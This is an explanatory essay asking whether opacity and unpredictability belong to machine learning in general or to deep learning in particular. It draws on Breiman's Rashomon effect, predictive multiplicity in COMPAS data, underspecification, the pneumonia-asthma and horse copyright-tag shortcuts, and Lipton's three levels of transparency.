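# Are opacity and unpredictability general to machine learning, or specific to deep learning?

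## The claim and the methods it covers

In machine learning, people supply examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure works out a program's behaviour from them. Deep learning is the branch that trains neural networks with many layers, including those behind today's chatbots and image generators. These networks are hard to understand, predict and correct. An engineer can read every number in one, but Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* points out that with billions of parameters, there are too many connections for anyone to trace across the whole system.

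People disagree about whether other ways of making AI, most of them older than deep learning, are also opaque and unpredictable. According to the essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, many writers on the web forum LessWrong blame the huge blocks of numbers that deep learning adjusts bit by bit, and conclude that builders should make systems from other components. *Research Agenda*, a plan for building "standalone world-models", aims at a model of the world that is both powerful and easy to interpret. By contrast, Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A change of method could remove the problem if neural networks cause it, but would help much less if the cause is fitting data, or letting any automatic search determine a program's behaviour.

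### Learning as a search

Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* explains machine learning by contrasting it with ordinary programming. To write a tic-tac-toe program by hand, a programmer has to know how to play well. A programmer who doesn't know how could list every possible strategy, play them all against one another, and keep the one that wins most often. Cotra considers this a very basic kind of machine learning.

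The example has all the parts of a real machine learning problem. The space of candidate models contains every function that takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move. The data for trying out the candidates are the games themselves, and the score could be 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. An optimisation algorithm searches the candidates for one that scores well. Trying every candidate is infeasible for problems much bigger than tic-tac-toe, so many methods use local search, which starts from a random candidate and repeatedly tries small changes, keeping those that improve the score.

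The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes two algorithms that are easy to confuse, the one that guides the learning and the decision procedure that the learning produces. People write the learning algorithm and can read it line by line, but nobody writes the decision procedure. Most complaints about opacity concern this procedure, which is the model.

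### The families of model

Suppose a bank wants to predict which mortgage applicants will repay. It could use any of the methods below, and the resulting models would look very different.

A linear model multiplies each feature (an input variable such as income or age) by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a single feature, this is the school equation y = ax + b. In linear regression, training means finding the a and b that minimize the squared error. A formula gives them directly, so training involves hardly any searching.

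A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each path through it ends in a prediction. In a tree that predicts loan defaults, the first question might be whether the applicant's income is above some threshold and, if it is, the next might be whether they have missed a payment in the last two years. The usual training procedure picks one question at a time, choosing the one that best separates the repaid loans from the defaults.

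Ensembles combine many small models, most often trees. A random forest trains hundreds of trees on random samples of the records and takes their average or majority vote. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors.

A nearest-neighbour method barely trains. It stores the past applicants, finds the few most like the new one, and predicts from how their loans turned out. Kernel methods refine this idea by computing f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k measures how alike two applicants are and αᵢ is the weight that training gives to past applicant xᵢ. The support vector machine is the best-known kernel method.

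A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values: P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ). In a stock example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which wets the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. An expert can draw the arrows, or a program can find them by fitting data.

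Evolutionary search imitates mutation and selection. In genetic programming, as Creel describes it, candidate programs built from a large pool of program fragments compete at a task, and the fittest randomly swap parts and mutate before the next round. The resulting programs tend to be long and unintuitive, and people may know what class of algorithm they have without knowing the specific algorithm.

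Hand-written systems involve no learning, since people write the rules. In logic-based systems, each rule is a statement with an exact meaning, and the program derives conclusions from these statements. Hand-written code can still become hard to understand. Creel gives the example of climate models, in which programmers join sub-models of oceans, clouds and sea ice and patch the joins with "kludges", local fixes that work for no principled reason. The algorithm such a model actually runs may be rather different from the tidy one on paper.

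A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. Cotra's smallest example takes three numbers. Six weights combine them into two sums, and a simple function replaces any negative sum with zero, so the first result is h₁ = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃). The same steps, with four more weights, turn these two results, called hidden neurons, into two outputs. This network has ten weights, while the largest networks in regular use when Cotra wrote, in 2021, had hundreds of billions. Gradient descent trains a network by calculating, for every weight at once, how the score would change if that weight rose a little, and then moving each weight in the direction that improves the score. A linear model uses the features that people give it, whereas the hidden neurons amount to new features that nobody chose.

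The categories in this list overlap. Evolution is a way of searching and a neural network is a form of model, so an engineer can evolve the weights of a network. Bayesian networks can combine hand-written and learned parts. This matters later because some difficulties come from the form of the model and others from how it was produced.

### Control, opacity and unpredictability

Control over a system is the ability to specify what it should do, foresee what it will do, and correct it when it fails to do what it should. Opacity mostly makes a system harder to correct, since it is hard to repair a fault without knowing its cause, while unpredictability makes its behavior harder to foresee.

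Opacity is the degree to which people with full access to a system still cannot tell why it gives its outputs. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* separates three sources of opacity: a company may keep its code secret, a reader may lack the training to follow it, or a skilled reader may see everything and still find no reason that a person could follow. Burrell attributes the third, in a passage that Creel quotes, to a "mismatch between mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and reasoning on a human scale. A court order or a programming course can remove the first two whatever method the system uses, so only the third is relevant to comparing neural networks with decision trees.

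The speed of a computation is irrelevant here. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described processes as opaque when they run too fast for people to follow in detail. Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and that anyone can go through the steps afterwards.

A system is unpredictable to the degree that nobody can tell, without running it, how it will behave on new inputs or after new training. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, treat predictability as a separate requirement from transparency, and compare it to the legal principle that judges follow precedent so that people can plan around the law. Their best example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its move in a given position. If they could have, they would have been as good at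 chess as it was. But they had good reason to expect its moves to tend towards a win. Programmers can therefore understand how a program picks its moves, and be right about where those moves will lead, without being able to predict each one.

A system can also be opaque but predictable. If you swing a bat at someone's eyes, they will duck, and we can predict this while knowing very little about how the brain produces the reaction. The example comes from Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

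### The common view in 2013

Muehlhauser set out to describe a common view of which AI methods are transparent, and then to raise doubts about it. On that view, logic-based systems are more transparent than statistical ones. Among statistical systems, decision trees and Bayesian networks are more transparent than neural networks, and programs produced by evolution are about as opaque as neural networks. Transparency is also supposed to trade off against accuracy. In a 2009 work that Muehlhauser quotes, Nusser writes that support vector machines and neural networks predict well but are usually hard to interpret, while rule systems, trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well.

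Transparency is useful even when a system passes its tests, because testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs and inspection can cover the rest. A commenter on the forum copy of *Transparency in safety-critical systems* gave the example of quicksort, a standard program for sorting lists. If you time it on a thousand long random lists, the running time will appear to grow as n log n. But someone who can read the code can construct a rare list that raises the time to n², and use it to bring down the system that relies on the program.

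Muehlhauser quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky in favour of decision trees and Bayesian networks. In their example, a rejected mortgage applicant sues a bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm never receives the applicant's race, yet approvals of black applicants have been falling. In a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or was produced by evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that the model relies on addresses in poor districts.

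Muehlhauser's quotation leaves out the words about evolution, although his own survey reaches the same conclusion. It cites a 1998 book by Mitchell for the point that evolved programs contain so many irrelevant parts that finding the core by hand is sometimes almost impossible. So the older view always covered more than neural networks.

Muehlhauser's footnote to the same passage undercuts much of the ranking. He writes that Bayesian networks are more transparent than neural networks only up to a point, and that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no intuitive human concept is not necessarily clearer than a large neural network. The auditor in the bank story gets an answer because a node in the diagram stands for "address" and the auditor knows which one.

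The common view has little support, and most of that is practitioners' judgment. The closest thing to data is a graph by Schultz and Cronin that plots four methods by transparency and by how widely useful they are. Muehlhauser asserts that the trend holds more broadly. That may well be true, but a graph of four methods can't establish it.

Muehlhauser ends with three open questions. One is how transparency changes as systems grow. Two hundred logical rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network of two hundred nodes, but it is unclear how 100,000 rules compare with 100,000 nodes. He suggests the network might have an advantage, since a user can at least query it about X. A forum reply pointed out that this works only if some node represents X and the user knows which one. Another commenter answered that Bayesian networks also handle queries that match no single node, such as the probability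 of A given B. That is true, but someone still has to know what A and B stand for.

He also asks whether the categories track transparency, given that an engineer can write the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network. If they do not, calling a system "logic-based" does little to guarantee that it is transparent.

The remaining question is how much a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the interface people use to inspect it. Interfaces can matter a great deal. Muehlhauser mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because of a confusing display on a warship. If better tools could make a neural network as readable as a decision tree, some of the difference in readability between them would reflect the effort that has gone into tools.

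### Three versions of the general claim

The claim that opacity and unpredictability are general to machine learning can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that any machine learning method can produce a model that people cannot understand. It allows for models that are easy to understand, such as a line with two parameters. Evolved programs and Muehlhauser's unlabelled Bayesian network support this version, and it is compatible with neural networks being far worse than the rest.

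A much stronger version of the claim holds that every method has the difficulty equally. John Wentworth stated it in a 2022 title, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He argues that other models look clear mostly because people give their parts helpful names. Several commenters accepted the point about names but thought the title too strong. One imagined a problem that takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters to solve with deep learning and 5 with a probabilistic program. In that case, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. That seems right, and it refutes the claim that models of all kinds and sizes are equally hard to interpret.

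The same commenter then considered the case where N is a quadrillion and M a trillion. The probabilistic program is still smaller, but nobody can read either one. This suggests a version of the claim between the other two, that every method has the difficulty once it is equally capable. According to another reply in the thread to *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the comparison has to be like with like. A logical or probabilistic model can in principle solve anything that deep learning solves, but not if a person has to write the whole structure by hand. Some automatic process has to generate it, and then nobody has chosen what the parts mean.

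One participant in the discussion disagreed, pointing to large human-written programs that are useful and fairly intelligible, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's film-rendering software. These programs are good evidence that size alone does not make a system unreadable. They are weaker evidence about learned systems, and the participant conceded that programs that write such code automatically were at a very early stage.

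The version of the claim about equal capability matters most to anyone choosing a method and is also the hardest to test. A fair test needs two models that do the same job equally well, only one of them a neural network. Such pairs are easy to find for tables of bank records, but nobody has built a model without a neural network that matches one at open-ended conversation, so there the claim has to rest on argument.

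## Why training data leave part of a model's behaviour unsettled

Usually many models fit the same training examples, and they can give different outputs for inputs that the examples don't cover. The examples then underdetermine the model, which means that they narrow the choice without settling it. Any method that fits a model to examples has this problem, whether or not the model is readable.

### A worked example

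A linear model with two features computes f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose that in every training example, x₂ and the right answer both equal x₁. The model's output on these examples is then (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so it makes no errors whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all meet this condition, but for the new input (2, 1) they predict 2, 1 and 4 respectively. For any weights that fit the training data perfectly, the prediction is 2w₁ + w₂ = w₁ + 1, which can be any number because w₁ can be.

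Adding a million more rows with x₂ = x₁ would not narrow the choice of weights. The usual check, testing the model on examples held back from training, would not narrow it either, because all of these models pass. A single example in which x₁ and x₂ differ would determine the weights.

Training still has to return one model, so something other than the data must determine which one. The textbook formula for linear regression fails here because it would require dividing by zero. A common remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights. A slight penalty on w₁² + w₂² selects (½, ½), which predicts 1.5. A penalty on |w₁| + |w₂| rules out (3, −2) but leaves (1, 0), (0, 1) and everything between them tied, so the result depends on how the software works internally.

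Without a penalty, gradient descent gives an answer that depends on the starting weights. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), while training that starts from (2.5, −2.5) ends at (3, −2). In a neural network, the starting weights normally depend on a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

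Other families break the tie in other ways (assuming that the training values of x₁ cover the range from 1 to 2):

| Family | What breaks the tie | Prediction at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The order in which the program tries equally good questions | About 2 if it always asks about x₁, about 1 if it always asks about x₂ |
| Random forest | A random choice of features for each question, then an average over trees | Between 1 and 2 |
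| Nearest neighbour | The measure of distance | About 1.5 by ordinary distance, closer to 2 if x₁ counts for more |
| Kernel method | The similarity function k and the penalty | Depends on both |
| Bayesian network | The arrows, and the starting probabilities for combinations absent from the data | Depends on both |
| Evolutionary search | Which perfect program turns up first | 2, 1, 4 or something else |
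| Neural network | Starting weights, order of examples, penalties | Can change from run to run |
| Hand-written rules | The programmer's knowledge of the subject | Whatever the programmer intended |

Some of these tie-breakers are repeatable and others are random. The support vector machine uses a repeatable one, choosing the boundary between two classes that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples (Breiman, 2001, *Statistical Modeling*). Retraining it on the same data gives the same boundary, so it is more predictable than a network whose result depends on a random seed. But a repeatable rule can still pick the wrong model every time, because only the programmer in the last row can choose x₁ on the grounds that x₁ is what matters.

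### Rashomon sets

In real data, features seldom match exactly and no model is perfect, so the practical question is how many models do nearly as well as the best. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set along these lines:

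R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }

F is the model family, L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error we will accept. In the worked example, R(0) contains every pair of weights that adds up to 1.

Breiman found that quite different models can have nearly the same error, and he gave examples from three families of model. If you have 30 variables and want the best linear regression that uses five of them, there are about 140,000 combinations to choose from. Many typically come within 1% of the lowest error, and each suggests that different variables are important. When he removed a random 2–3% of the data and regrew a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random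 starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He gives these examples briefly and from his own experience. They show that the effect isn't limited to neural networks, but not which family it affects most.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict loan defaults from 23 features of people's credit histories. Most of the models did about equally well. The researchers then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the error measure of boosted trees by 18%, but that of logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, by only 2%. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit a person was using raised the error measure by 23% for logistic regression and not at all for a two-layer additive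 model. So an analyst's conclusion about what drives defaults will depend partly on the choice of method.

Breiman's remedy was to average many competing models, which makes the result more stable and often more accurate, but also more opaque. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F.

### Readable models that disagree about people

Two models with different weights can still make the same prediction for every person, and then the choice between them matters only to someone who wants an explanation. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) studies the more troubling case, where models of nearly equal accuracy make different predictions for the same person.

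Their smallest example has 100 points, 25 for each combination of two features that are each 0 or 1. The right answer is yes when exactly one feature is 1. No linear classifier gets all four groups right, but four different linear classifiers each get three right. Any two of those classifiers disagree on 50 points, and no point receives the same prediction from all four.

They use two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the Rashomon set would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if we swapped the best model for one other model in the set. To calculate ambiguity, they take each person in turn and search for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses that person's prediction. If its error is within the tolerance, the person counts as ambiguous. The search is exact when it finishes, so it can find models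 that ordinary training would never return.

Marx and colleagues applied this to eight American datasets about rearrest and failure to appear in court, each covering 5,380 to 114,522 people. At a tolerance of one percentage point of error, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In one dataset, from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. In the version of that dataset about violent crime, near-equal models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

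These are linear models with about 20 features, which the common view of 2013 ranked as easy to interpret. One rival has the same training and test error as the best model but reverses the prediction for a particular defendant. Being 25 or younger adds 0.5 points to the score in the best model and 10.3 in the rival. A lawyer could read either list of weights in a minute and see how it produced the prediction, but would find no reason in either list for the court to use that model and not the other. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the same difficulty in lending, and borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for an applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would approve.

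How much room there is for conflict depends on how hard the problem is. If two models give different yes-or-no predictions for a person, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the errors of both models added together, which gives the bound

discrepancy ≤ 2L(f̂) + ε.

In the COMPAS data, where the best linear model is wrong about a third of the time, the bound is about 66%, far above the 17% that Marx and colleagues found. If the best model were wrong 1% of the time, the bound at the same tolerance would be 3%. The bound holds for any family of models, so a neural network that is almost always right can differ from similarly accurate networks on only a small share of cases in data like its training data, but the bound does not limit how much they differ on other data.

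*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates that two models can also make identical yes-or-no predictions but assign the same person different risks. This matters if a judge or a doctor acts on the estimated risk.

### Counting the good models

Researchers can now list the whole Rashomon set for decision trees. Ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less, too many to check one by one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, built a program, TreeFARMS, that avoids most of this work. It scores each tree by its error plus a penalty for every leaf (an end point of the tree). For each partly built tree, it calculates the best score the tree could reach if all its unfinished branches turned out perfect. If even that score is too poor, the program discards the partial tree and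 every tree that could grow from it.

On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS took about 46 seconds to find about 10⁸ trees that scored within 10% of the best. In the same time, a method that samples trees by their probability found 488 distinct trees. Random forests and repeated training on parts of the data found around 20,000. Most of the trees from the other methods scored outside the 10% tolerance. On COMPAS, with a weaker penalty on leaves, 10¹² trees scored within 15% of the best.

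Those numbers overstate the practical uncertainty, because the count includes trees that look different but make the same predictions, and 15% is a generous tolerance. The data also settle some things. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, all the good trees relied most on how often the person already went to bars. When Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the people from another dataset, the best tree sometimes changed, but trees that had done well usually still did well. This fits Breiman's experience with regrown trees, and it means that the best model can change even when the set of good models hardly does.

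Nobody can make the same list for a large neural network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing the exact set of near-best models is generally intractable for networks, so researchers train a pool of models and keep those that perform close to the best. It also separates the number of near-best models from how far their predictions differ and how far they rely on different features. A network could have vastly more good settings of its weights than a tree has good forms, yet those settings could differ less in their predictions, so the families can't be ranked by counting models.

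A pool of models may be good enough for measuring conflicting predictions if people build it well. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in their penalties, they found an ambiguity of 10% on the COMPAS data instead of the true 44%. However, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small sets of models closely matched a version of the ambiguity measure computed from roughly two million trees, provided that the models varied in their training data as well as their settings. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise treats changes in the data and in the learning procedure as sources of arbitrary decisions, alongside the Rashomon set.

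### Differences that appear only in use

In the worked example, the models agreed until an input broke the link between x₁ and x₂. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in working systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-back data. They worry that these models may behave very differently in use, and that arbitrary details of training decide which one the builder gets.

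Two of D'Amour and colleagues' examples use very simple models. The first is a standard epidemic model with hand-written equations and only two numbers to fit, the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that rate. A β of 0.5 with infections of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with infections of 10 days. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right, but they still found pairs of values that fitted the early cases identically and predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting produced different pairs depending on where it started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

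In their second example, D'Amour and colleagues used a linear model to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that analysts keep one from each cluster and drop the rest. The researchers built 1,000 models using different choices of variants. All did about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. On a "non-British" group, their performance varied much more widely, and a model's rank in the British group barely predicted its rank in this one (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match). The standard rule for choosing variants did no better than choosing at random.

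Deep networks showed the same pattern. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 were identical except for the random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well at the task, but they differed in how much they associated occupations with men or women, which nobody had specified. The correlation between a version's associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

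Underspecification occurs in a two-parameter epidemic model, in linear models and in deep networks. The experiments don't show that it is equally bad in all of them, because each used different data and a different test. They do suggest that what a builder can do about it depends on the model. In the epidemic and gene models, D'Amour and colleagues could say in advance which quantities the data left open. With the deep networks, they had to train many copies and see where their behaviour differed.

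### Asthma and copyright tags

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not for the reason that matters. Two of the best-known cases come from outside deep learning.

In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to train several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could go home. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

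A neural network trained on the same records was the most accurate model, but the team decided not to use it. They could read the bad rule in the rule-based model, and they feared that the network had learned the same pattern along with other mistakes nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each feature and some pairs of features. It also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could see the asthma contribution on a graph and change or delete it.

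The other case is an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016) and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019). It converted each photograph into a Fisher vector, a long list of statistics about small patches of the image, and fed this to a linear support vector machine. The classifier recognised horses well. Heatmaps of the parts of each photograph that influenced the result showed that, for many horse pictures, the important part was a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had one. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it found a horse.

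These two faults have different causes. D'Amour and colleagues cite the pneumonia work as a case where the training data conflict with the intended use. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, so any accurate model of the records has to reflect that, whatever its family or random seed. The horse classifier's reliance on the tag, by contrast, was one of several ways to score well. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a neural network that was about as accurate on horses and relied mainly on the animals themselves. That network had already trained on a much larger collection of images, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour neural networks.

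The models differed in how easily people could see and repair the fault. In the rule learner, the fault was a sentence, and in the additive model it was a curve that a doctor could edit. The horse classifier was linear in its last step, but its weights applied to thousands of patch statistics that readers couldn't interpret, and no single weight represented the tag. Finding the fault took the same kind of heatmap that researchers use on neural networks, and the natural repair was to clean the photographs and train again. Avoiding deep learning made the fault visible only where people could understand the model's features.

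### Why many good models can help

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her co-authors reply that a large Rashomon set is mostly good news. If many models are about equally accurate, some are probably simple, and people can choose one of those.

Semenova and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of a model family that belongs to the Rashomon set. If 1% of a family of 100,000 complicated models are nearly as good as the best, and the simple models are spread through the family as if at random, each simple model has a 99% chance of not being a good one. With 526 simple models, the chance that none is good falls to about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent.

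Simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. Their more realistic argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one that behaves almost identically. A Rashomon set large enough to hold many clearly different models would then hold many simple ones too, because each of those models has a simple neighbour. Part of the theory depends on errors over all possible future data, which nobody can measure. A builder who wants to know whether a good simple model exists for a particular problem still has to look for one, and experiments are needed to find out how often the search succeeds.

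The reply is stronger on practical grounds. Rudin and colleagues point out that ordinary training returns one model, and a user who spots a flaw in it has to change the settings and start again. With the whole set of good models, the user can browse the alternatives. One tool displays 1,365 good trees for the COMPAS data and lets people filter them. Another lets experts reshape the curves of an additive model, as a doctor might do with the curve for asthma. A user can also search the set for the fairest model, or check a company's claim that no fairer model of equal accuracy exists.

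But simplicity doesn't settle which model is right. In the worked example, "the answer is x₁" and "the answer is x₂" are equally simple, yet they predict 2 and 1. A person who sees both can ask which feature should matter, but has to find the answer outside the data. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) warns that analysts can abuse this freedom through "x-hacking", picking whichever model supports the story they want to tell. Fairness goals may not narrow the choice to one model either. When Marx and colleagues broke ties on the COMPAS data by looking for equal accuracy across racial groups, 102 models remained.

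The argument also works best for problems where outcomes depend partly on chance, or noise. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) links this noise to large Rashomon ratios. When outcomes are noisy, a complicated model tends to fit accidents in the training data and then do badly on held-back data, so analysts move to a simpler family, where a larger share of the models is close to the best. Loan defaults and rearrests are noisy in this way, because two people with identical records may later act differently.

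By contrast, Rudin and colleagues note that the set can be tiny when a complicated function determines every answer exactly. Their example is training a simple model to imitate a complicated one already in use. The complicated model's outputs contain no noise, so making the imitation simpler usually makes it less accurate.

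## Why a system with readable parts can be unreadable as a whole

A person who can read every part of a trained model may still be unable to tell why it gives its outputs. The parts might be yes-or-no questions or weights on named features, but the output depends on how they combine.

### Lipton's three levels

Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand how its learning algorithm behaves, for example if they can prove that training will reach a single solution.

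Whether a person can simulate a model depends mostly on its size. Cotra's small neural network has ten weights, so a person can calculate its output by hand, while a linear model with 10,000 features takes 10,000 multiplications. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise says that a person can't work out a decision by thought alone when there are very many rules, even if each rule is simple.

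Decision trees complicate this, because a tree can be enormous and still quick to use. A full tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has about a million end points, but reaching one takes only 20 answers. Someone could check any single decision in a minute without knowing what the tree does with other inputs. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single output.

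Decomposability requires meaningful inputs, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Even a weight on a meaningful feature can mislead. Lipton mentions that the link between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 old people and 100 of 1,000 younger people are vaccinated. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. Overall, though, 82 of the 900 vaccinated people catch flu (9.1%), against 76 of the 1,100 unvaccinated (6.9%). A linear model fitted to these records gives vaccination a negative weight if it includes age and a positive weight if it doesn't. A reader who sees only the model without age could conclude that the vaccine is harmful.

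Linear models do best on algorithmic transparency. Lipton notes that we understand the shape of a linear model's error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. The proof fails in special cases, such as when two features are always equal. For deep networks, nobody can guarantee in advance that the training methods will work on a new problem. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

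Later surveys use these terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is wrong under Lipton's definitions. A decision tree with two splits, on columns named V14 and V17, is trivial to simulate, but nobody can explain its parts if nobody knows what the columns record. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* calls nearest-neighbour methods algorithmically transparent because their procedure for producing an output is clear, so it applies the term to prediction rather than training.

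On Lipton's definitions, the families compare roughly like this:

| Family | Can a person run the whole model? | Do its parts mean something? | Do people understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | With few features | If the features do, but weights depend on which others are present | Yes, usually with one solution |
| Decision tree | If it is shallow | If the features do | The steps are simple, but small changes in the data can change the tree |
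| Tree ensemble | Not at ordinary sizes | Each question does, but each tree gives only a share of the output | The steps are simple, but there are many of them |
| Nearest neighbour | Only with few stored examples | The examples do, but the distance may not | There is hardly any |
| Support vector machine | Only with few examples | The examples do, but the similarity may not | Yes, with one best boundary |
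| Bayesian network | If it is small | If people know what the nodes stand for | Mostly, if people draw the arrows |
| Evolved program | If it is short | Often not | The steps are simple, but where they lead is not |
| Hand-written rules | If there are few | Usually | There is none |
| Neural network | If it is tiny | The inputs may, but hidden neurons usually don't | Only in part |

No model family does well in every column at every size, so researchers who want a simulatable model restrict its size as well as choosing its family. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares methods that people consider interpretable, limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason. It also tests a program that searches for the smallest adequate tree, and symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas.

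### Two hundred trees

A decision tree of depth 8 asks up to eight questions in a row. Each question doubles the number of possible paths, so the tree can have 2⁸ = 256 leaves. That is a lot to read, but it would fit on a large poster. A boosted ensemble of 200 such trees can have 51,200 leaves, and its output is a sum over all the trees:

f(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T₂₀₀(x)

The path through a single decision tree explains its output, but in an ensemble of 200 trees, a loan applicant follows 200 paths, with up to 1,600 questions in total. Each path ends in a leaf that raises or lowers the ensemble's output by a small amount. If one tree adds 0.3 and another subtracts 0.4, neither path alone explains the result. To find out how a slightly higher income would change the result, a reader has to know which trees would send the applicant to a different leaf, and then add up the changes.

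The number of trees is only part of the difficulty. If 10,000 trees each split the data once, on one of 20 features, all the trees that split on income can be added together into one curve that shows income's total contribution at every level. The same works for the other 19 features. The result is an additive model with 20 curves, like the one in which doctors could see the effect of asthma.

Deeper trees don't collapse in this way. When each tree applies two tests in a row, a leaf can depend on a pair of features, and 20 features form 190 pairs. With eight tests in a row, a leaf can depend on eight features at once. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight features from 20, and nobody can draw the contribution of even one such combination on a page.

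Large linear models avoid this problem because their parts don't interact. A model with 10,000 features is far too long for a person to simulate, but raising one feature by one unit always changes the output by that feature's weight, whatever the values of the other features. In a deep tree ensemble or a neural network, the effect of that change usually depends on the rest of the input, even when the model has the same number of parameters as the linear one.

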